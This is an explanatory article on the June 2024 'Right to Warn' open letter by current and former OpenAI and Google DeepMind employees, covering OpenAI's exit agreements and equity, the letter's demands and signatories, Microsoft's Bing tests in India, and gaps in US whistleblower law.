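# The 2024 "Right to Warn" Letter from AI Company Employees

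## Background: secrecy at AI companies and OpenAI in early 2024

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them came from OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to promise not to silence or punish staff who warn others about the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The letter grew partly out of conditions common to many technology companies, such as secrecy about unreleased products and pay in company shares, and partly out of a turbulent half-year at OpenAI.

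### What employees know and outsiders cannot check

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Few organisations can build such a model because it takes billions of dollars' worth of computing equipment. The company that makes a new model holds most of the direct evidence about how it behaves.

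The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result of secrecy at AI companies as "information asymmetries". Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are respectable. For training data, the report lists protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and the model's security. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous depends heavily on what its developer chooses to publish.

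A company might test whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, find that the model does alarmingly well, retrain it, and get a reassuring score on a second test. It may then publish only the second score. Unlike the employees who ran the tests, an outsider who reads that score cannot tell how many attempts came before it, how long the testers had, or whether anyone on the team thought the retraining had merely hidden the problem.

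Outsiders may not even know that a model exists, because a company can use it internally, for instance to speed up its own research, well before selling access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities of such models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them, which suggests that the public does not routinely learn these things. Outsiders may know even less in future. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small and these are forecasts, but the researchers know the industry well.

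Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a company followed its own safety procedures. Kevin Roose reported one example in the New York Times on 4 June 2024. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had set up a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this when the report appeared, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Shaw was speaking for the company under suspicion. The two companies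 held the records that could settle the matter by showing which model ran in which test and who had approved it.

Secrecy at AI companies explains the interest in whistleblowers, people inside an organisation who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or, in some cases, a journalist. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that whistleblowing has been especially effective where insiders know much more than outsiders, as in cases of corporate wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the letter, lists disclosure by employees as one way information can leave an AI developer in exceptional circumstances. It also notes that a disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help someone defeat a company's security.

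Whistleblowers also risk retaliation, or punishment for speaking up. The familiar form is dismissal, but they can also be sued or, at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, lose those shares.

### Contracts and company shares

Employees of technology companies commonly sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal their company's non-public information. A nondisparagement agreement forbids the signer to criticise the company, even if the criticism uses only public information.

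An engineer who leaves an AI company may know that a model failed a safety test. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal the failure, but she can still say on the radio that she finds the company's published safety policy reckless. A nondisparagement agreement forbids that criticism, even though the policy is public. If she has signed both, she can do neither, and her silence may look like approval.

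An AI company that could not keep its methods secret would have trouble competing, and a stolen model could be used to do harm. These are good reasons for confidentiality, but they are a weaker defense of nondisparagement, which protects the company's reputation and can restrict criticism that uses only public facts and reveals no secrets.

A company may ask for either promise when an employee joins or leaves. The papers it asks a departing employee to sign make up the exit agreement. According to a passage from the news site Vox quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI's exit agreement contained both kinds of promise, and departing employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

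That threat matters because equity, a stake in the company, often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, according to Business Insider. People accept a relatively low starting salary in return for a stake that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. The stake usually arrives in instalments, so an employee who leaves two years into a four-year grant has typically earned half of it. That half is called vested equity, and it is ordinarily understood to belong to the employee, just as salary already earned does. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

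Vested equity in a private company, however, is harder to sell than shares in a listed one. Former employees of a listed company can normally sell their shares on an exchange without asking the company. A private company's shares have no such market, and its rules usually control how employees may sell them, as Windows Central noted in its coverage of the OpenAI affair. Many holders therefore wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they may sell some of their shares to investors. Even someone whose equity is worth millions on paper can depend on the company for years for the chance to sell any of it.

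Equity gives the employer power over people who have left. An employer's strongest sanction is ordinarily dismissal, which is useless against someone who has already resigned. But if the company can cancel a former employee's stake, or merely exclude them from the next tender offer, they could still lose a lot of money by criticizing it. A cautious person with most of their savings in company shares may keep quiet even if the company never carries out the threat or makes it openly.

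### AI ethics and AI safety

People who worry about what AI companies are doing fall roughly into two overlapping communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms, such as a hiring system biased against women or the treatment of low-paid workers who label disturbing material so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it. Google's dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the best-known AI ethics researchers, had made the company's treatment of internal critics a public issue some years before the letter. AI safety deals mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced systems, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Much of this work looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) paraphrases OpenAI's definition of AGI as autonomous systems that can do the most economically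 valuable work. Some AI safety researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement inspired by utilitarianism that has taken a strong interest in threats to human survival. Prominent computer scientists such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun regarded the threat as overhyped in 2024, and many in AI ethics object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. AI safety researchers answer that some disasters leave no chance to learn from the mistake. The two kinds of work are not always easy to separate. Goldman observes that some of the better methods for keeping today's chatbots from producing racist language came from people working on the control of future systems.

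### OpenAI from its founding to May 2024

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would work for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it had created a "capped-profit" company to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, up to 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The company could now attract employees with "startup-like equity". The nonprofit's board kept control, and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came before their own financial stake. The letter's signatories from OpenAI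 had worked for this capped-profit company. OpenAI replaced the structure in October 2025, and its staff now hold ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned OpenAI from a fairly obscure laboratory into one of the most valuable private companies in the world. A year later, its board used the power that the company's structure gave it to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced the removal on 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who made the decision.

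The decision lasted five days. Some 745 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned under a new board. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, as OpenAI confirmed at the end of the month. Employees probably had financial motives as well as loyalty to Altman. His removal had endangered a planned tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that staff stood to make millions from their equity if the company remained a commercial startup. Equity can also discourage former employees from criticising a company.

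The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate Altman's removal, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board, which also announced an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had, among other things, misinformed the board about the few formal safety processes that the company had. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive partly because it doubts what it hears about safety, even if it doesn't object to any particular product. But OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation,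 so outsiders had little with which to judge between the accounts. If Toner was right, even the directors had trouble finding out what safety checks the company carried out.

The episode was decisive for some employees. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He later told Goldman that the removal of three board members focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal", though he acknowledged having no inside knowledge of what happened at the top. The NZ Herald reported that he had already urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and that, by his account, Altman claimed to agree but changed little. In April 2024 he resigned, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that this put about $1.7 million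 of vested equity at risk, the great majority of what he owned, though he ultimately kept it. Lawfare noted that Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on AI governance, had left at about the same time. In April OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, reportedly for leaking information.

More senior departures followed in May. On 14 May OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving, in a warm message from Altman that mentioned no disagreement. Sutskever and Jan Leike had together led the "superalignment" team, which worked on ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned the same week and was much blunter, writing in a public post on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the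 post and the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team, which had existed for less than a year. Within days Fortune (2024) listed OpenAI's failure to give the team the computing power it had promised among the company's troubles. Leike's complaint carried particular weight because he had run the work he said the company was neglecting, but it was a general judgement and did not identify a dangerous product or a broken rule that an outsider could investigate.

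In the same week, Vox revealed the terms of the exit agreements, and OpenAI said that it would drop the nondisparagement clauses. On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced a new Safety and Security Committee and disclosed that it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee; its other members were five senior employees, and outside experts would advise it. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms. As chief executive, he would be helping to judge whether his own company was careful enough. OpenAI promised to tell the public which recommendations it had adopted, in a manner "consistent with safety and security", which left the company to decide how much to disclose. By then,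 Kokotajlo and several other former employees, prompted by the departures of Sutskever and Leike, were preparing to speak out together.

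## What the letter says and who signed it

Kokotajlo's group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on its own website the same day Kevin Roose's story ran in the New York Times. The letter is about a page long. It opens with the signatories' belief in AI's potential to bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity", then covers the risks and the position of employees who see them, and ends with four requests to AI companies. Company names appear only beside the signatures.

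### The argument

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, which guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public could adequately reduce.
2. AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and specially designed forms of corporate governance will not change this.
3. The companies know a great deal about their systems that outsiders do not, have little obligation to share it, and will not all share it voluntarily.
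4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, the public must rely on a few people to hold them to account, including those who work or have worked there.
5. Confidentiality agreements, fear of retaliation and gaps in whistleblower law keep those employees quiet.
6. AI companies should therefore make four commitments to employees who raise concerns.

The letter's claims about what companies must disclose, what employees have signed and what the law protects are factual, and anyone with the contracts and statutes could check them. Its claims about what AI will do and how companies will behave are largely predictions. The signatories give nine citations on risk but almost no other evidence for either kind of claim.

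The signatories were right about disclosure in the United States. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required AI companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety-testing plans but, as TIME pointed out in its report on the letter, it did not require them to tell the public. More than two years later, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decided what the public learned about their safety incidents.

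The signatories write that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME that leading AI companies defined confidential information so broadly that any public criticism was risky. Saunders had also signed a nondisparagement agreement, and feared that the interview might cost him access to equity worth millions of dollars, although OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI research scientist who opposed the letter, replied that employees had always been free to talk about the dangers of AI in public, and did so constantly, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. The AI blogger thezvi quoted the reply in *OpenAI #8* and doubted that this was the only limit. But Achiam had a point, because the signatories' claim is strictly true only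 of concerns that an employee cannot explain without inside information, though nobody outside the company can raise those concerns instead.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought confidentiality agreements were among the strongest restraints on criticism. She also mentioned two restraints that a promise about contracts would not remove: the companies' informal power, such as making life harder for a critic's colleagues, and many researchers' wish to remain neutral experts.

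One recent case supported the prediction about corporate governance. OpenAI's nonprofit board, presumably the kind of arrangement the signatories meant by "bespoke structures", had removed Altman and then had to take him back. Later testimony also supports the signatories' doubts, but points to a cause other than money. In a video deposition for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, reported by Piedmont Exedra, the former director Tasha McCauley said she had at first been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure, which she thought could resist pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". McCauley was on the losing side of that dispute, so her account is not neutral, but if it is right, a board with full legal power over a company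 can still fail because it does not know what is going on.

The letter's case for letting employees speak out would hold without several of its premises, most obviously the risk of extinction. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to the NZ Herald, which reprinted Roose's story. A reader who puts it at zero may still want an engineer to be able to reveal that a company has skipped a safety test it promised to run. The argument also doesn't depend on the claim about financial incentives, since well-intentioned companies make mistakes too, and their employees are well placed to notice. Effective government oversight would weaken the case more, because the public would have another way to find out about dangers, though inspectors often need someone inside to tell them where to look.

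The argument depends on the assumption that employees who are free to warn will do more good than harm, which the signatories never defend. An employee may be mistaken about a danger, or may reveal something that a competitor or a criminal can use. The signatories evidently thought about this, because two of their demands limit the disclosure of secrets, but they do not explain why those limits would be enough.

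### The risks

The letter lists the dangers in one sentence, which begins with "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", continues with manipulation and misinformation, and ends with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The harms become more severe and more speculative as the list goes on. Inequality already existed, and misinformation was already a known use of AI, although its effects were easy to exaggerate. When OpenAI published its first account of covert influence operations that used its products, a week before the letter, Casey Newton of Platformer found little in it to report. Extinction was a forecast, which the letter qualifies with "potentially".

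The letter lists inequality first because the signatories are describing a range of risks, not ranking them by importance. Readers from AI ethics therefore meet a familiar concern before the one that many in their community distrust. The three items are not meant to be a complete list. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who helped organise the letter, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Newsday that the group also worried about fairness, misuse of AI products and job losses.

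The signatories add that AI companies, governments and other experts have all acknowledged these risks, and give three citations for each group. TIME identified one of the company statements as a text Anthropic published in March 2023. Anthropic warned that the consequences "could be dire" if a system much more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests. It also mentioned disruption to employment and power structures, and the toxicity and bias that developers had already encountered, so the text covers much of the same range of risks as the letter.

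Citing the companies is a good tactic, because a company that has published a warning can hardly call it alarmism when employees repeat it. The citations are weaker as evidence that the risks are real. A company might have commercial reasons to describe its technology as powerful enough to be dangerous, and it can acknowledge a risk while thinking it very unlikely.

The signatories allege no specific incident, such as a dangerous model or a broken safety rule. They justify their fear of retaliation by citing "the history of such cases across the industry" but mention no case. Newton remarked that the charges seemed thin, possibly because, as the letter itself suggested, the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That may be so, but an outsider cannot tell whether they were forbidden to describe a scandal or had none to describe. At least one signatory said he had nothing to report.

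The argument does not strictly need an incident, since people install fire alarms in buildings that have never burned, but an example would have made it easier to follow. Jacob Hilton, another signatory formerly at OpenAI, gave a hypothetical one on the day of the launch. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it will test its models for severe dangers. Hilton thought it thorough, but the team running the tests works under commercial pressure and might have too little time to do them properly. An employee who saw this could complain only to the company, and the public would have no good way of knowing that the company had broken its commitment.

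### The four demands

The signatories ask each company to commit to the following:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
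3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees take risk-related concerns to the public as well as to those three bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

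All four demands depend on the term "risk-related", which the letter does not define. The signatories describe the risks so broadly that the term could cover a complaint about a biased hiring tool as well as a report that a model had tried to escape its developer's control. This breadth suits a coalition whose members worry about different things, but a company that accepted the demands would be unsure what it had agreed to.

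The letter asks AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism. It does not ask them to stop using nondisclosure agreements, although Roose's story reported that the group wanted this too. The signatories accept that companies may protect their trade secrets and that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public.

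### Signatories and endorsers

Thirteen people signed, seven of them by name.

| Employer | Named signatories | Anonymous signatories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (former) | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| OpenAI (current in June 2024) | none | 4 |
| Google DeepMind (former) | Ramana Kumar | none |
| Google DeepMind (current in June 2024) | Neel Nanda | none |

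Four of the thirteen signatories still worked at OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind, so descriptions of the group as "thirteen former OpenAI employees" are wrong about six of them. Roose's story mentioned nine OpenAI insiders, two fewer than the letter lists. TIME's report had the right numbers but slightly exaggerated the argument by describing employees as the only people who could hold the companies accountable, where the signatories had written "among the few".

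Kokotajlo wrote in his April resignation email that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and he used nearly the same words in a public statement on 4 June, the day the letter came out. This may be why the letter is mistakenly quoted as saying that its signers had lost confidence in the company.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Kokotajlo told Roose that they feared retaliation. OpenAI had about 770 employees the previous November, so the four made up about half of one per cent of the staff, or less if the company had grown. Four signatures don't show that concern was widespread inside OpenAI, but they also reveal little about how many others agreed, because an employee who feared the company might not have risked signing even anonymously.

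The named signatories had different experiences. Ziegler worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 and helped develop techniques that later contributed to ChatGPT's success. He said he had never been afraid to speak out internally, but had since become worried about the race to commercialise AI. Saunders joined in 2021, hoping the company would grapple with questions such as how much power people would have once machines could do their jobs. By the time he left in February 2024, he thought it was putting off such questions to release products.

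Nanda, the only signatory to give his name while employed at one of the two companies, had different reasons for signing. He had no warning to give about Google DeepMind or his former employers, including Anthropic, and no particular criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought that any company trying to build AGI had to prove that it deserved the public's trust, and that a protected right to speak out was an important first step. He also wanted to make clear that the letter was about more than OpenAI. Readers might well have thought otherwise, because eleven of the thirteen signatories came from that company.

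Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter and are listed separately from its signatories. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, and all three had already warned that future AI systems could threaten human existence. Their support gave weight to the claim that the risks deserve attention, but added less to the claims about contracts and retaliation inside the companies, which rest on the employees' word.

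### The launch and the companies' replies

The organisers differed in tone. Ziegler said he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting every frontier AI company to increase oversight and transparency. Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. He and his allies also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, and he called for a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" to take charge of AI development. That goes well beyond the letter, in which the signatories ask nothing of lawmakers and make only demands that companies could accept immediately, without new legislation.

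Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar and activist, represented the group without pay. He had previously advised Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who accused the company of putting profit before safety. Lessig told Roose that the law typically protected people who reported illegal activity, but that employees of AI companies needed to be able to discuss risks that might not involve illegal activity. He called employees "an important line of safety defence". In an article for CNN, he urged OpenAI and other companies to adopt the four commitments.

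OpenAI replied politely but made no new commitments, and the statement from its spokesperson Lindsey Held did not accept or reject any of the four demands. Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would continue to engage with governments and civil society. The company added that employees could already use an anonymous "integrity hotline". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to its week-old Safety and Security Committee. Both were internal to OpenAI, whereas the signatories had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

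Google was quieter still. A spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

### Microsoft's Bing tests in India

The launch produced one concrete allegation. Kokotajlo claimed in Roose's story that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the approval of the joint deployment safety board. Newton called this Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint". Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Shaw, Microsoft's spokesperson, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

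Microsoft reversed that denial after the New York Times published the story in June 2024, confirming that Bing had run small tests in India with an early version of the model that became GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Those were the two central points of Kokotajlo's account, which he had only heard secondhand.

Microsoft had discussed its Indian tests before. In February 2023, when the newly launched Bing chatbot was in the news for its bizarre conversations, the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. It gave Futurism a similar statement for *Beta Busted*. These statements are compatible with the later admission, because a test that began with one model in 2020 could have been using another by 2022. Futurism also reported that testers had complained about the chatbot's behaviour on Microsoft's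 own forum by late November 2022. This supports Kokotajlo's account of strange conduct, but users' complaints cannot establish which model was responsible.

A review procedure existed at the time. In a document for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that it had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft later said that the GPT-4 review did not come before the small tests in India. Shaw's statement that a "predecessor" of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release is compatible with Microsoft's account if the procedure was older than the board's final form.

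A 2025 book about OpenAI by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey added a charge against Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, he had failed to tell OpenAI's board that Microsoft had run the Indian tests without the joint committee's approval. Windows Central took the same account from the Journal. According to the excerpt, Altman also told the board in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

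Microsoft has admitted that the tests took place, but what Altman told the directors is less certain because Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom may have had quarrels with him.

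## Why whistleblower law did not cover these risks

The signatories wanted promises from companies partly because they thought the law would not help them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They were right about the law in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters. But in June 2024 some American statutes protected people who reported dangers that broke no law, and an AI company that misled people about safety might already have been acting illegally.

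A whistleblower law forbids an employer to punish someone for a protected disclosure. Whether a report is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. Congress has never passed a general law of this kind for private employees, only narrow ones. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, put the number at about 60, covering subjects from meat safety to tax evasion. None of them dealt specifically with AI.

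### The main statutes in June 2024

| Law | Who could use it | What they could report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, bank, mail and wire fraud, breaches of securities rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Complaint to the Department of Labor, then possibly a lawsuit, for the job back and lost pay |
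| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Anyone who reports to the regulator | Violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Lawsuit for the job back and double the lost pay, and sometimes a share of the fines |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Federal government employees and applicants | Illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety | Almost anyone, unless the information is classified or another law forbids its release | Complaint to a federal watchdog or employment board, which can restore job and pay |
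| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Public and private employees in California | Suspected violations of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit for losses, and a civil penalty |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone who discloses a trade secret | Suspected violations of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no protection against dismissal |

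Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. Both protect people who report financial wrongdoing. Sarbanes-Oxley was of little use at OpenAI, which was not publicly listed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, so its American staff could use the act, but only to report fraud or a breach of securities rules. Dodd-Frank can also help staff at private companies, because a company that sells shares privately still must not defraud the buyers. It also offers whistleblowers money, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 of them since its programme began.

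For most people at frontier AI companies, the Californian statute mattered more. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for them. It is unusually broad because it covers reports of violations of virtually any law, according to WorkLawyers' employment-law guide. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has broken the law, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake. An employer who retaliates faces a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act, according to Shouse Law, a Californian law firm. That is trivial for a company worth billions, although the employee can also sue for her losses.

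The statute requires an employee to suspect a violation, with one exception for reports of unsafe working conditions, as CSUDH's workplace notice *Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. That exception concerns the safety of employees, so an engineer could use it to report faulty wiring in the server room but probably not a model that might help a stranger make a weapon.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees from lawsuits and criminal charges for revealing a trade secret, but only if they do so in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity does not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, whoever she tells.

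### "Substantial and specific" danger

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act comes closest to what the signatories wanted. A government employee who "reasonably believes" that she has evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety may report it even if nobody has broken a law.

The case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, helped define the phrase. In 2003 Chambers told the Washington Post that she had too few officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway they patrolled. The Interior Department dismissed her. In 2008 a federal appeals court listed three things to consider in such cases: how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won an order for her reinstatement in 2011. The danger she described was far smaller than human extinction, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI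 Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

Some private employees had similar rights to warn about lawful conduct. A railroad worker may report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, and New York protects reports of serious public dangers at private companies. California's main whistleblower statute had no such provision for dangers to the public. Illinois has since adopted wording close to the federal act's.

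The standard would not have covered everything in the letter. Bullock and Arnold think a 2025 federal bill that uses the same phrase would probably not protect reports about "highly speculative future harms". An employee with test results showing that a model gives effective help with cyberattacks has something specific to report. Kokotajlo's belief that the race to build AGI would probably end in disaster is much harder to fit under the standard, because the danger came from the whole industry's direction and he could not say when it would arrive.

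### A safety test cut short

Suppose an engineer works for a privately owned AI company in San Francisco. The company has promised, in a voluntary policy, to spend six weeks testing each new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. Managers stop the tests after ten days to meet a launch date, and the company releases the model without saying anything about the tests. President Biden's executive order required developers to report on safety tests, but not to complete the tests in their own policies. The company has probably not violated any law by breaking its promise.

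The engineer might first complain to her manager. California's statute covers reports to a superior, but she has no violation to report. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply, because the company is not listed and she is not alleging fraud. Dodd-Frank protects people who go to the SEC, which she has not done, and the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover private employees. None of these statutes would stop the company from dismissing her for complaining. The company would have difficulty suing her, though, since a manager is entitled to know about the company's own tests.

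She might instead write to a government agency. The California statute allows that recipient too, but she would still have no violation to report. She could now also be sued for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If her letter contained trade secrets, the company could sue over those too, and the federal immunity would not apply because she was not reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations. A court might refuse to enforce the confidentiality agreement because it harmed the public, but she could not count on that, and the Institute for Law & AI observes that even an unenforceable agreement can deter people.

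An employee who went to a journalist would be in the worst legal position. Neither California's statute nor the trade-secrets immunity protects leaks to the press, even about crimes. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidence. If she had also signed a nondisparagement agreement, it could sue her for the criticism itself. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) adds that Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank do not override trade-secret law for a worker who goes public.

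How much she could be sued for would depend on what she revealed. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The design of the biological test might be a trade secret. Its ten-day length probably is not, but it would still be confidential. So she might break her contract by giving her warning, even if she revealed no trade secret.

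A government scientist who learned of the same test would have a stronger claim, but not a certain one. Because the test was stopped early, the company would not know whether the model was dangerous, and a court would have little evidence of how likely harm was. The scientist's case would be much stronger if the first ten days had produced alarming results. A law that protects reports of danger can therefore fail to cover reports of inadequate testing, which is one of the things AI employees are best placed to notice.

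*Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence's Unique Risks* (Lovely, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical scenario from Todor Markov, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI after nearly six years. The company runs the promised tests but publishes only the reassuring results. A worried employee does not know whom to tell and cannot name a law the company has broken. A terrorist later uses the model to make a biological weapon. Several former OpenAI employees told Lovely that the scenario was plausible.

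*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) advises against filling this gap by making whistleblower protection conditional on a company having broken its own safety policy. Employees could report many breaches of a detailed policy but almost none of a vague one, so companies would have a reason to promise less.

### What existing law could reach

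Judges in most states have also barred employers from dismissing people for reasons that violate an established public policy. Lawyers disagree about how far this protection extends. Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, recognise it, and that an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact" should be covered without proving a violation of law. But Wilson and colleagues, who count 44 states, say courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. If Kohn is right, the engineer might have a claim against the company for dismissing her, but she would find out only after losing her job and suing. By November 2024, Kohn was less hopeful. He said in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) that the "vast majority" of issues raised by developing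 technology would not be covered, and that courts would be reluctant to act where Congress had not.

Fraud law offers employees a firmer basis for protection. They might be protected for reporting that a company lied about the risks of AI, even if they have no protection for reporting the risks themselves. Suppose the company in the example stops the tests after ten days but tells investors that it completed all six weeks. That may be securities fraud if the claim matters to their decision to invest. The engineer could then report it to the SEC under Dodd-Frank, even though the act has nothing to do with biological weapons. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, made this point to TechTarget in June 2024.

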